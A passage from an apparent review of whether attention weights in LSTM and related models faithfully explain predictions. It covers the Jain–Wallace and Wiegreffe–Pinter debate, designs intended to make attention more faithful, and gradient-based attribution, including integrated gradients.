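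Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights randomly among its words 100 times, leaving the hidden states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. For the review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. Many texts had a small median change even though one word had a large share of the attention.

Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two sets of weights with their average. It is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the sets put their weight on entirely different words. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives a divergence of 0.37. In every dataset, the search found weights with a divergence near the maximum for many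 texts. Alternatives were only slightly harder to find for texts with one dominant word.

The limit of 0.01 is less strict than it looks because it applies to the probability, not to the score before the squashing function. A score of 6.2 gives a probability of 0.998, and a score of 4.4 gives 0.988. When the model classifies a review this confidently, the alternative weights can therefore lower the score by 29 percent and stay within the limit.

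Positive diabetes predictions were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternatives close to the original weights. When the model predicted no diabetes, the search easily found distant ones. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes. The formula supports this explanation, because if only one or two states have a high score, the weights must stay on those states to preserve the total. Whether the weights can be replaced therefore depends on how the evidence is spread over a text's hidden states, and can differ between texts in the same model.

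Their example from the artificial stories is less persuasive. The question is "Where is Sandra?", and the story says that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra travelled to the garden. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how the search moved the attention from Sandra's "garden" to John's, which is irrelevant to the question, while the output hardly changed. But both words give the correct answer, "garden". Wiegreffe and Pinter remark that the alternatives in the question-answering examples pick another word of the right type, which is unsurprising.

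Jain and Wallace acknowledged several limits. They did not treat gradients as the truth, and they tested only a few kinds of attention and no translation. They noted that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights. They also noted that a prediction might have several adequate explanations, and thought a model should then highlight all of them. They concluded from the search that one cannot say a model made a prediction because it attended to the input in a specific way, which is a narrower claim than their title makes.

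### Must an explanation be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights are not free parameters. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states, using parameters trained with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. Making the model itself attend to "was" in one review would mean changing the parameters, which would change the weights in every other review too. Jain and Wallace had therefore not found a model that produces the alternative weights. Ju and colleagues (2021), whom Bibal and colleagues cite, went further and said that a network with manipulated weights isn't even a trained model.

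How strong this objection is depends on the question being asked. Replacing the attention weights while holding everything else fixed is a reasonable way to test whether a prediction needed those particular weights, and often it did not. Finding out whether a model could have learned to attend elsewhere and still predict as well requires training a model.

They also objected that people use attention as "an" explanation, not "the" explanation, so finding another explanation does not refute the first. This is clearly right for a review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful", because either word alone is reason enough for the verdict. It is less clear when the attention is on "was", which is no reason for the verdict unless the hidden state there carries evidence from other words.

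The three-state example suggests a better defence. The model used the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the states added 1, 0.3 and 0 to the score. Under alternative A they would have added 0.6, 0.7 and 0. The total is 1.3 in both cases, but the actual contributions were still 1, 0.3 and 0. If other weights give the same prediction, then the prediction did not need the original weights, but this does not show that the contributions computed from them are wrong. This defence applies only to the products α_t s_t, not to a heat map of the weights alone.

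Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed much of the disagreement to different meanings of "explanation". They argued that an explanation that only has to be plausible need not be unique, and that people have to judge its quality. Jain and Wallace wanted explanations to show how the inputs led to the output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted uniqueness as a well-defined requirement for explanations of that kind. Under this requirement, it is a problem for attention as an explanation if a model can reach the same prediction with very different weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter set out to test for this with trained models.

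### Four tests with trained models

Wiegreffe and Pinter rebuilt Jain and Wallace's bidirectional LSTM and used six of its original binary classification tasks. In their talk slides, they reduce their tests to three conditions for faithful attention: the model should need attention, the attention should be hard to manipulate, and the weights should be useful outside the network that learned them.

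To find out whether the models needed attention, they trained versions in which every hidden state had the same weight. The scores are F1, which combines the share of true positives that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right:

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
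| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

"Attention is not not Explanation" found that learned attention made little difference on SST, AG News and 20 Newsgroups. It argued that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", dropped the two news datasets from its later tests, and kept SST as a borderline case. The weak correlations for 20 Newsgroups therefore come from a task on which attention hardly matters.

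A model trained with uniform attention weights can adapt to them, so this test shows whether some model could do without learned weights, but not whether the trained model in question does. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured both in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. On Yelp reviews, training with uniform weights lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while imposing uniform weights on a model that had learned its own lowered it by 6.3 points. On IMDB, the drops were 0.8 and 6.3 points. A model can therefore depend on its attention weights even if another model would manage without them.

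Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary by chance. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values and compared the weights. On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar from run to run. For patients without diabetes, they varied a great deal, so the distant alternatives that Jain and Wallace had found for these patients are less impressive. But if retraining alone can rearrange the weights, we can learn little from them about which words in the text matter for the task, though each model may still depend on its own weights.

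In their third test, they put the attention weights into a simpler network, which processes each word separately and then averages the results using those fixed weights. If the weights mark useful words, the simpler network should predict well. The table gives its F1 score with weights from four sources. The weights in the last row come from a second LSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to have different attention.

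| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better in the simpler network than the weights that network learned for itself, on all four datasets. Arbitrary weights could not have this effect. The result also shows that the weights carry some information about the words at their own positions, even though the LSTM's state at each position also contains information about surrounding words. But the LSTM reads the whole text before it computes the weights, so they can give the simpler network information about context that it couldn't obtain by itself. The test also measures only whether the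 weights are useful to another network, and the LSTM's own prediction might still have depended on words other than those with high weights.

### A second model with different attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most direct reply to Jain and Wallace was to train a whole second model to imitate the first model's predictions while attending differently. For each text, training minimised the difference between the two predictions minus λ times the divergence between the two sets of attention weights. A larger λ pushes the second model's attention further from the first's but may make the imitation worse. Unlike the earlier search, training had to find a single set of parameters that works for all texts.

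It often succeeded. The table shows the most accurate second models whose attention diverged from the original model's by more than 0.4 on average. The change in prediction is the average difference between the two models' output probabilities.

| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, second model | Change in prediction | Divergence of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
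| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Raising λ to 0.001 affected the datasets differently. The IMDb model still had an F1 score of 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. The SST model scored 0.815 at a divergence of 0.623. The Diabetes model reached a divergence of 0.646, but its score fell to 0.690. Uniform attention had also reduced performance most on Diabetes, which Jain and Wallace had singled out as an exception.

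Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in prediction against the divergence of the attention. They had decided beforehand that a curve rising steeply at small divergences would mean attention is hard to manipulate, and that one rising slowly at first would mean it is easy. Most of the curves rose slowly, which they acknowledged supported Jain and Wallace. But the earlier text-by-text search had reached much larger divergences for the same change in prediction, so they called its results a considerable exaggeration. In one review fragment that praises "brilliant and moving performances", that search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while their second model still gave several words weights above 0.1.

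When λ was 0, training didn't push the weights apart, and the second model's attention stayed close to the original, with divergences from 0.043 on IMDb to 0.098 on Diabetes. Ordinary training to match predictions therefore doesn't lead to wildly different attention, so the alternatives that exist have to be searched for deliberately.

The weights in the last row of the previous table also came from the second models at λ = 0.001. They were much worse guides than the original weights on three datasets, but not on Anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception partly to the second model's attention being closer to the original on that dataset. They took the poor results as evidence that ordinary attention learns something real about the words that the altered attention loses.

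The IMDb results also suggest that an LSTM can classify reviews well while attending to positions whose own words are poor evidence, presumably because the hidden states at those positions carry evidence from other words. The second LSTM was as accurate as the first (0.905 against 0.902), but its weights gave the simpler network an F1 score of 0.700, below the 0.863 from uniform weights. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that an LSTM's heat maps highlight the right words.

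Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that alternative attention weights exist for LSTMs on some tasks, and that this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true account of a decision. But they denied that anyone had shown attention to be useless as an explanation. In a shorter account for a general audience, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they decline to give a general verdict because the weights worked better on some datasets than on others.

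### Does the answer depend on the task?

Vashishth and colleagues thought that text classification was the wrong place to look. They compared it with tasks that involve two texts, such as language inference and question answering, and with translation. The table gives the accuracy of networks with the attention of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, except for translation, where the measure is BLEU:

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform in training and use | Uniform in use only | Shuffled in use |
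|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| News topics (AG News) | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Changing the weights hardly affects news classification but ruins translation. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this difference to what the weights depend on. When a task has only one text, the attention layer computes each state's raw score from that state alone, so it works like a gate that scales the state. With two texts, the score also depends on the other text, and in translation it depends on what the network has written so far. They conclude that the weights explain predictions only in tasks with two texts, including translation.

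Calling the weights gates doesn't by itself show that they are uninformative, because a gate also determines how much of a state reaches the output. The experimental contrast is more convincing, but for language inference the architecture largely guarantees that contrast. In the basic model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence can influence the prediction only by changing the weights. Uniform weights remove that influence, and accuracy is then 33.9 percent, about what guessing among three equally common answers would give. This proves that the model needs the weights, but not that the words with the largest weights are the ones that mattered.

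The evidence on that narrower point is mixed. Vashishth and colleagues compared removing the most attended item with removing a random one. In tasks with two texts and in translation, removing the most attended item had a substantially larger effect when its weight was much larger than the random item's, while in classification the difference was small. But attention can be essential to a task and still rank the words differently from the gradients. Jain and Wallace also tested tasks with two texts, and the correlations with gradients were no better there: 0.36 to 0.42 for language inference and 0.20 for questions on CNN articles, against 0.37 for IMDB.

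Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most attended words were relevant to the prediction, for 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. On IMDB, the judges found the original attention meaningful in 84 percent of cases and the shuffled attention in 12 percent, but the model's accuracy only fell from 91 to 84 percent. On the artificial stories, shuffling reduced accuracy from 98 to 24 percent. Attention that looks sensible is thus common in both tasks, but the correct answer depended on it only in the stories, so the IMDB judgments measured the plausibility of the attention weights rather than their faithfulness.

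### Why use attention at all?

In 2020, Bastings and Filippova observed that the goal of most papers in the debate was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the explanation was usually for a model's developer, who needs it to be faithful more than plausible. They argued that there is no good reason to use attention for that purpose. Gradients, relevance propagation and input removal were designed to score inputs, and they typically take into account the whole computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe only one point in that computation. They found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients instead of just using the gradients.

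This argument does not depend on attention being replaceable or unreliable, so the dispute over alternative weights does not affect it. Attention also saves little computation. It requires only a forward pass, but a gradient adds just one backward pass and takes one line of code. Even for translation, where attention matters most, Bastings and Filippova cite work by Ding and colleagues (2019) in which gradient methods matched words to their translations better than attention did. Bastings and Filippova still consider the role of attention inside a network worth studying, and accept that attention could be a useful explanation for other people and purposes. In one study they cite, attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

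Reviewing the debate in 2022, Bibal and colleagues answered that networks already learn attention to improve performance, so it would be convenient if it could also serve as an explanation without additional tools. They also noted that the debate had prompted researchers to design attention that explains more. Neither point shows that existing attention weights are better than the alternatives for a developer who wants to know which words mattered. Bibal and colleagues add that those alternatives can also mislead, and that how to evaluate faithfulness remains an open question. They also discuss a finding by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that a model's attention can conceal inputs its predictions depend on.

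The review found that papers on the two sides often used different tasks, networks and definitions, and did not always cite each other. It also includes a philosophical objection from Grimsley and colleagues (2020), who argue that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation because their effect on the output cannot be isolated from the rest of the network. If so, experiments cannot find a causal explanation in the weights alone. A year later, Chaszczewicz saw no way to guarantee that attention would work as an explanation on a new task, because results had varied so much.

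### Uniqueness after the original dispute

Researchers still disagree. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) follows *Attention is not not Explanation* in treating attention over the sentences of a legal case as one useful explanation among others. It supports this choice by removing the most attended sentences and checking how the predictions change. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) sides with Jain and Wallace, and uses their result as a reason to alter parts of the attention mechanism instead of only looking at the weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the matter as contested and notes that the original studies mostly concerned classifiers. It shifts 16 to 24 percent of the attention in language models and tests whether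 their behaviour changes in the predicted direction, which is more demanding than testing whether the output changes at all.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) makes the weights unique by mathematically removing the part of them that has no effect on the weighted averages. In the three-state example, adding 0.1 to the first and last weights and subtracting 0.2 from the middle one changes neither the sum of the weights nor the score. Subtracting as much of this pattern as each set of weights contains leaves the same weights in all three cases, about 0.48, 0.33 and 0.18. The paper calls the result efficient attention.

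This doesn't fully answer Jain and Wallace. Two sets of weights have the same efficient attention if they produce the same average vector, but Jain and Wallace required only that the prediction stay nearly the same, and many different average vectors can meet that requirement. In a short text whose hidden states have many components, there is usually no pattern to remove, so efficient attention is identical to ordinary attention. Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee that the efficient weights are faithful to the model. In the example, they are the most even weights that give a score of 1.3, and the model never used them.

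Requiring an explanation to be unique also causes problems outside attention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines mechanistic explanations, which try to identify the algorithm that a network carries out. Its example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the network.

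## Can a model be built so that its attention weights are faithful?

Researchers have also tried to make attention weights better explanations by changing the network itself. Some changed what the attention layer averages, some made the hidden states less alike, and others added a new goal to training. Several changes made predictions depend more on the attention weights. It is harder to show that the weights became better guides to which input words mattered, because most of the changed networks still mix information from different words in their hidden states. The new weights also apply only to the changed network, so a hospital that already uses an ordinary LSTM can't use them to explain that LSTM's predictions.

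### Attending to the inputs themselves

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a model for health records. Each time step is a visit, and the input x_j records with zeros and ones which diagnoses, medications and procedures appear in visit j. The model uses recurrent networks only to compute weights, and keeps their hidden states out of the average:

1. A matrix turns the codes of each visit into an embedding, v_j = W_emb x_j, which contains no information about other visits.
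2. A recurrent network reads the embeddings from the latest visit to the earliest, and softmax turns its outputs into one attention weight α_j per visit.
3. A second recurrent network reads them in the same order and produces a vector β_j, with components between −1 and 1.
4. The model computes c = Σ_j α_j (β_j ⊙ v_j) and predicts from W c + b.

If the weights are held fixed, steps 1 and 4 only scale and add. The score before the final squashing function therefore splits exactly into the constant b and one contribution for each code k in each visit j:

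ω_jk = α_j W(β_j ⊙ W_emb[:, k]) x_jk

Here W_emb[:, k] is the column of the embedding matrix for code k. Unlike attention weights, these contributions can be positive or negative, and they add up. Choi and colleagues suggest using the largest α_j to find the influential visits, but under their formula, the visit with the most attention may not contribute the most.

The formula still doesn't show how the recurrent networks computed α and β. A code can affect the prediction by changing the weights on other visits, and its contribution doesn't include that effect. Suppose a medication contributes −0.1 and also lowers the weight on an earlier visit, so that a disease recorded there contributes 1.0 instead of 1.4. Removing the medication would raise the score by 0.5, five times the size of its contribution.

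This seems to happen in Choi and colleagues' case of a patient who had skin problems and later heart problems. Adding two heart medications to the record lowered the predicted risk of heart failure from 24.7 to 21.7 percent. The medications had negative contributions, but the contributions of two heart conditions in the last visit also fell. Reversing the order of the original visits lowered the risk to 9.0 percent. The embeddings were the same and a plain sum ignores order, so the whole difference came from the weights. The weights hold everything the model has learned about the order of events, but the formula takes them as given.

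The design barely reduced accuracy. Its AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with heart failure above a random one without, was 0.8705, against 0.8706 for a GRU network and 0.7900 for logistic regression. The evidence on interpretability is much weaker. The paper describes only one patient, whose skin problems contributed little to the prediction and whose heart problems contributed a lot. This is plausible but doesn't test faithfulness.

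Choi and colleagues had the networks read backwards to imitate doctors, who look at recent visits first. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapted the model to forecast the glucose levels of people with diabetes and found no benefit from reading backwards.

### Making the hidden states less alike

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, kept attention over hidden states but changed the states. They argued that the states of an LSTM point in such similar directions that the weights hardly matter. For example, if the states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the average (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), nearly the same vector. If the states were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap would change the average from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

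They measured the similarity with conicity, which is the average cosine of the angle between each state and the mean of all the states:

conicity = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, mean of h_1, …, h_T)

The nearly parallel pair has a conicity of 0.995. The perpendicular pair has a conicity of 0.71 rather than 0, because each vector is also part of the mean. For T perpendicular vectors of equal length, conicity is 1/√T, so it depends on the length of the text. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore computed conicity for random directions, and got 0.25 for film-review sentences and 0.02 for hospital discharge summaries. The hidden states of trained LSTMs had a conicity between 0.43 and 0.77 on all their datasets.

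High conicity makes it likely that different attention weights will give the same prediction, but doesn't guarantee it. Cosines ignore the lengths of the states, and the final layer may amplify a small difference. With θ = (0, 50), the two nearly equal averages above give scores of 4 and −4. The diabetes data may be a real example. The LSTM's conicity there was 0.61, higher than on Yelp reviews, yet Tutek and Šnajder report that every change they made to a trained diabetes classifier's attention weights reduced its F1 score to 0.

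Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to spread the states out. Their Orthogonal LSTM computes an ordinary state ĥ_t and then subtracts the part that lies along the sum s of all the earlier states:

h_t = ĥ_t − (ĥ_t · s / s · s) s

Applying this to the nearly parallel pair leaves the first state unchanged and turns the second into (0.02, −0.20), which is roughly the part of it that was new. The Diversity LSTM uses the usual equations, but its training loss includes a penalty proportional to conicity. The table gives accuracy in percent, with conicity in brackets. The last column is for a network with attention that processes each word separately.

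| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 (0.68) | 80.0 (0.20) | 80.1 (0.28) | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 89.5 (0.69) | 88.5 (0.08) | 88.7 (0.18) | 88.3 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 (0.61) | 92.0 (0.08) | 87.1 (0.12) | 85.4 |
| SNLI | 78.2 (0.56) | 77.0 (0.12) | 76.5 (0.27) | 75.4 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.1 (0.45) | 58.2 (0.06) | 54.3 (0.07) | 37.4 |

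On film reviews, the new networks were hardly more accurate than a word-by-word network, which uses no context, so they may have become more transparent partly by using less context. They must still use some, because they did far better than the word-by-word network on the CNN questions. An attention weight in these networks therefore still applies to a word in its context.

The strongest evidence that the repair works comes from removing hidden states in order of attention, as Serrano and Smith had done. On several datasets, the new networks' decisions changed after far fewer removals than the ordinary LSTM's. Shuffling the weights also changed the new networks' outputs much more. Paraphrase detection and question answering were exceptions. In paraphrase detection, it still took many removals to change the new networks' decisions, presumably because the task depends on the whole sentence.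 In question answering, the ordinary LSTM's decisions already changed quickly, because it attended to the answer word itself.

Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate network to find a short extract from each text that was enough for the prediction, and measured the share of attention that went to the extracted words. With the Diversity LSTM, this share rose from 35 to 62 percent on SST, even though the extracts were shorter. On Amazon reviews it rose from 35 to 40 percent, but the extracts grew from 16 to 24 percent of the text, so the attention per extracted word fell.

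Their other results are weaker evidence of faithfulness. The correlation between attention and gradients rose on most datasets, but two scores can agree and both be wrong. Attention to punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6 to 3.1 percent, and judges preferred the new heat maps for 72 percent of the reviews, but these two results concern plausibility.

### Keeping each state close to its word

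Hidden states can differ from one another while having little to do with the words at their positions. Tutek and Šnajder addressed this second problem. Classification training does not reward keeping information about each word, so they changed the network or its training to make each state h_t retain more of its own word's embedding e_t. One version, called tying, adds a penalty proportional to the average of ‖h_t − e_t‖². Another hides 15 percent of the words and trains the network to predict them from context as well as to classify.

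Their main test was to shuffle the trained attention weights and measure the fall in F1, which they wanted to be large. These are the results for tying:

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tying | Fall when shuffled, ordinary | Fall when shuffled, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
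| Anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Tying made the predictions depend much more on the weights and lowered F1 by about one point or less. Guessing hidden words was less reliable. It increased this dependence on all five datasets with the attention function of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, but not on SST or IMDB with dot-product attention, which scores each state by its product with a learned vector.

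Since shuffling shows only that the network depends on its weights, Tutek and Šnajder also estimated the mutual information between states and embeddings, which measures how much one reveals about the other. On SST, tying raised it from 2.3 to 4.9. Adding the embedding to the state raised it further, to 5.1, but this network still had much of the leakage between positions that they had found in ordinary LSTMs, since a state can carry information about its own word and about the other words too. Passing a single state through the final layer alone gave an average probability of 0.69 in this network, compared with 0.71 in the ordinary network and 0.59 with tying. Tying seems to work better because it pushes the state towards the embedding, so the state holds less information from other positions.

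This is better evidence about input words than the shuffling test alone. It is still indirect, because Tutek and Šnajder did not delete words from the text. They also say their method is by no means foolproof. In preliminary runs on IMDB with three LSTM layers instead of one, shuffling lowered F1 by only 21.3 points with tying and 1.4 points without it.

They also define a relevant word as one that a human reader would judge relevant, and call for datasets annotated with these judgments. Such annotations would measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility rather than faithfulness.

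### A fixed score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras added something to the average that context cannot affect. Their method, task-scaling, learns a number s for each word in the vocabulary and multiplies the hidden state by it:

c = Σ_t α_t s_t h_t

In the simplest version, s_t is a learned weight for the word multiplied by the sum of the components of the word's embedding. The word "awful" then has the same s in every text, but its attention weight α_t still depends on context.

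The table gives their word-deletion results for the LSTM, averaged over their five datasets, with and without the simplest version:

| Ranking | Class changes after deleting the top word: without → with | Words deleted before the class changes: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 6.2% → 4.8% | 56% → 48% |
| Gradient | 6.5% → 10.9% | 44% → 21% |
| Attention times gradient | 8.3% → 12.8% | 44% → 20% |

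The attention weights became worse at picking the most important word and only slightly better at ranking the rest. This is because, with a linear final layer, state t adds α_t s_t (θ · h_t) to the score, so a heat map of α_t now omits s_t as well as θ · h_t. Attention times gradient includes both factors, since the derivative with respect to α_t is s_t (θ · h_t), so the gain applies to this product and not to the weights alone.

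The gain from task-scaling may not be entirely in faithfulness. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that in 40 of 50 comparisons, attention times gradient with task-scaling needed fewer word deletions to change a prediction than integrated gradients, gradient times input or leave-one-out scores did without it. But these comparisons are between different networks, some with task-scaling and some without. Task-scaling usually reduced the deletions that the other three methods needed too, so it probably made the classifiers' predictions easier to change by deleting words, whichever method chose the words.

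### Should changing the weights change the prediction?

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, had almost the opposite aim to Tutek and Šnajder. They regarded attention as unfaithful because it varies with the random starting values of training and with trivial changes to the text. In their example, an ordinary model classifies a sentence calling a film "horrible" as negative with 99.9 percent confidence. Swapping two words for synonyms changes the prediction to positive, at 59.2 percent, and also changes the heat map.

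Their method trains replacement weights with a three-part objective. The new weights should give nearly the same prediction as the original ones, the largest weights should fall on the same words, and small disturbances of the new weights should hardly change the prediction. For the third part, training repeatedly searches for the disturbance within a fixed size that changes the prediction most, and reduces its effect.

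The method made the models more stable. When Hu and colleagues added small random noise to the word embeddings, the average change in a bidirectional LSTM's output on SST fell from 18.6 to 0.8 on their scale, while F1 fell only from 0.809 to 0.802. The attention weights barely changed.

But a stable explanation isn't necessarily a faithful one. If replacing two words with synonyms flips a model's decision, a faithful heat map may have to change too. The third part of the objective has a deeper problem. In the ideal case Hu and colleagues describe, disturbances of any size leave the prediction unchanged. The weights would then have no effect on the prediction, which is what Jain and Wallace counted against attention. In practice, limiting the size of the disturbances prevents this extreme, because larger ones can still have large effects. The second part also has a problem, because weights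 that must favour the same words as ordinary attention will repeat its mistakes.

Hu and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly, using two measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction when the highest-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so a good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. For the bidirectional LSTM, their weights did better than ordinary attention on both measures on all four datasets. Because training favours the same top words as before, some of the improvement may come from how the new predictions respond to missing words rather than from a better ranking.

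Choosing a suitable attention function is a simpler approach. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested whether the most attended hidden states also carry the most information about the output. The match was most consistent for a bidirectional LSTM with the attention function of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, but it failed when the weights were nearly equal. Their measure pools states with the same attention rank from many texts, so it can't show whether the heat map of any single text is faithful, and it concerns hidden states rather than words. The starting values can also matter. Tutek and Šnajder's dot-product attention always converged to equal weights under their software's default settings, and its heat maps were blank until they changed the initialisation.

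### Recent clinical and time-series models

Current work on time series usually tests attention by removing inputs, and the results give mixed support for the weights. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares attention with other methods on hospital records. On one dataset, attention had an average comprehensiveness of 0.096, compared with 0.085 for integrated gradients and 0.143 for the paper's own method. On a second dataset, attention's average was only 0.047.

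*Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026) presents an influenza forecasting model that uses attention to connect case numbers with text. Masking the most attended weeks damaged its forecasts more than masking random weeks, and masking the least attended weeks did the least damage. This held when anywhere from 1 to 12 weeks were masked. The random comparison makes this a better test than the one in *CVTA*, which masked only the most and least attended inputs. But the paper cautions against reading the result causally, because recent weeks may both attract attention and matter most to a forecast. If so, a rule that always highlighted the latest weeks might pass the same test.

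Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, added an attention layer to StageNet, a recurrent model for patient records, and also trained a transformer. They tested both models on predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. On a score combining comprehensiveness and sufficiency, attention weighted by its gradients beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations of model and task, and ran about 15 times faster. Fan and colleagues conclude that adding attention to a recurrent model may be a practical way to make it more interpretable. They did not test raw attention weights, so their evidence supports only gradient-weighted attention.

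They also report that the extra layer did not harm performance. That is fair for death and length of stay, but for ketoacidosis, F1 fell from 0.168 to 0.057. However, the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a decision threshold, stayed at about 0.08.

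## What do gradients say about a time step, and when do they mislead?

Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each input. A small change at an early time step reaches the output through every later hidden state, so the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all those steps:

∂y/∂x_t = ∂y/∂h_T · ∂h_T/∂h_(T−1) · … · ∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t · ∂h_t/∂x_t

In the four-step recurrence h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t, each step from one state to the next multiplies the gradient by 0.5. A change in x_1 passes through three of these steps to reach h_4, so the gradient of h_4 with respect to x_1 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

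Gradient times input gives each input's exact share of the output here because the recurrence is linear. As the first input rises from 0 to 4, each unit adds 0.125 to the output, so the whole effect can be calculated from the slope at 4. In a nonlinear network the slope changes as the input rises, and the slope at the end can be very different from the average. A few nonlinear functions, such as the larger of two numbers, also give scores that add up to the output, but the tanh and σ functions in an LSTM don't.

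### Flat slopes

A function is saturated where its output has almost stopped responding to its input. The tanh function levels off near 1, so its slope at a large input shows almost nothing about how much that input raised the output:

| x | tanh(x) | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0997 | 0.990 | 0.0990 | 0.0997 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.762 |
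| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 | 0.030 | 0.995 |

Gradient times input is lower for x = 3 than for x = 0.1, although the larger input produced ten times as much output.

Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the slope along the whole path from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. For tanh between 0 and 3, the average slope is 0.332, and multiplying it by 3 gives 0.995.

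The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of (x_i − x′_i) times the slope for input i. Integrating that rate over the path gives the total change. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026), which applies the method to a network that detects disturbances in the solar wind, cites completeness as a reason to prefer the method to plain gradients.

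Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (2026), a comparison of methods for recommendation systems, uses 20 integration steps. For tanh(3), 20 steps give 0.92 instead of 0.995 if the slope is taken at the end of each step. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output reveals such an error. The benchmark then takes the Euclidean norm of each time step's scores, so the step scores no longer add up to that change.

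Completeness doesn't guarantee that each score is sensible. For example, the function x_1(x_2 − 0.5) outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 1. As the inputs rise together from a reference of 0 to 1, the slope for x_1 goes from −0.5 to +0.5 and averages 0, so x_1 gets a score of 0 and x_2 gets the full 0.5. Yet setting x_1 to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Integrated gradients guarantee a nonzero score for an input that changes the output, but only when no other input differs from the reference.

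### The reference input and the path

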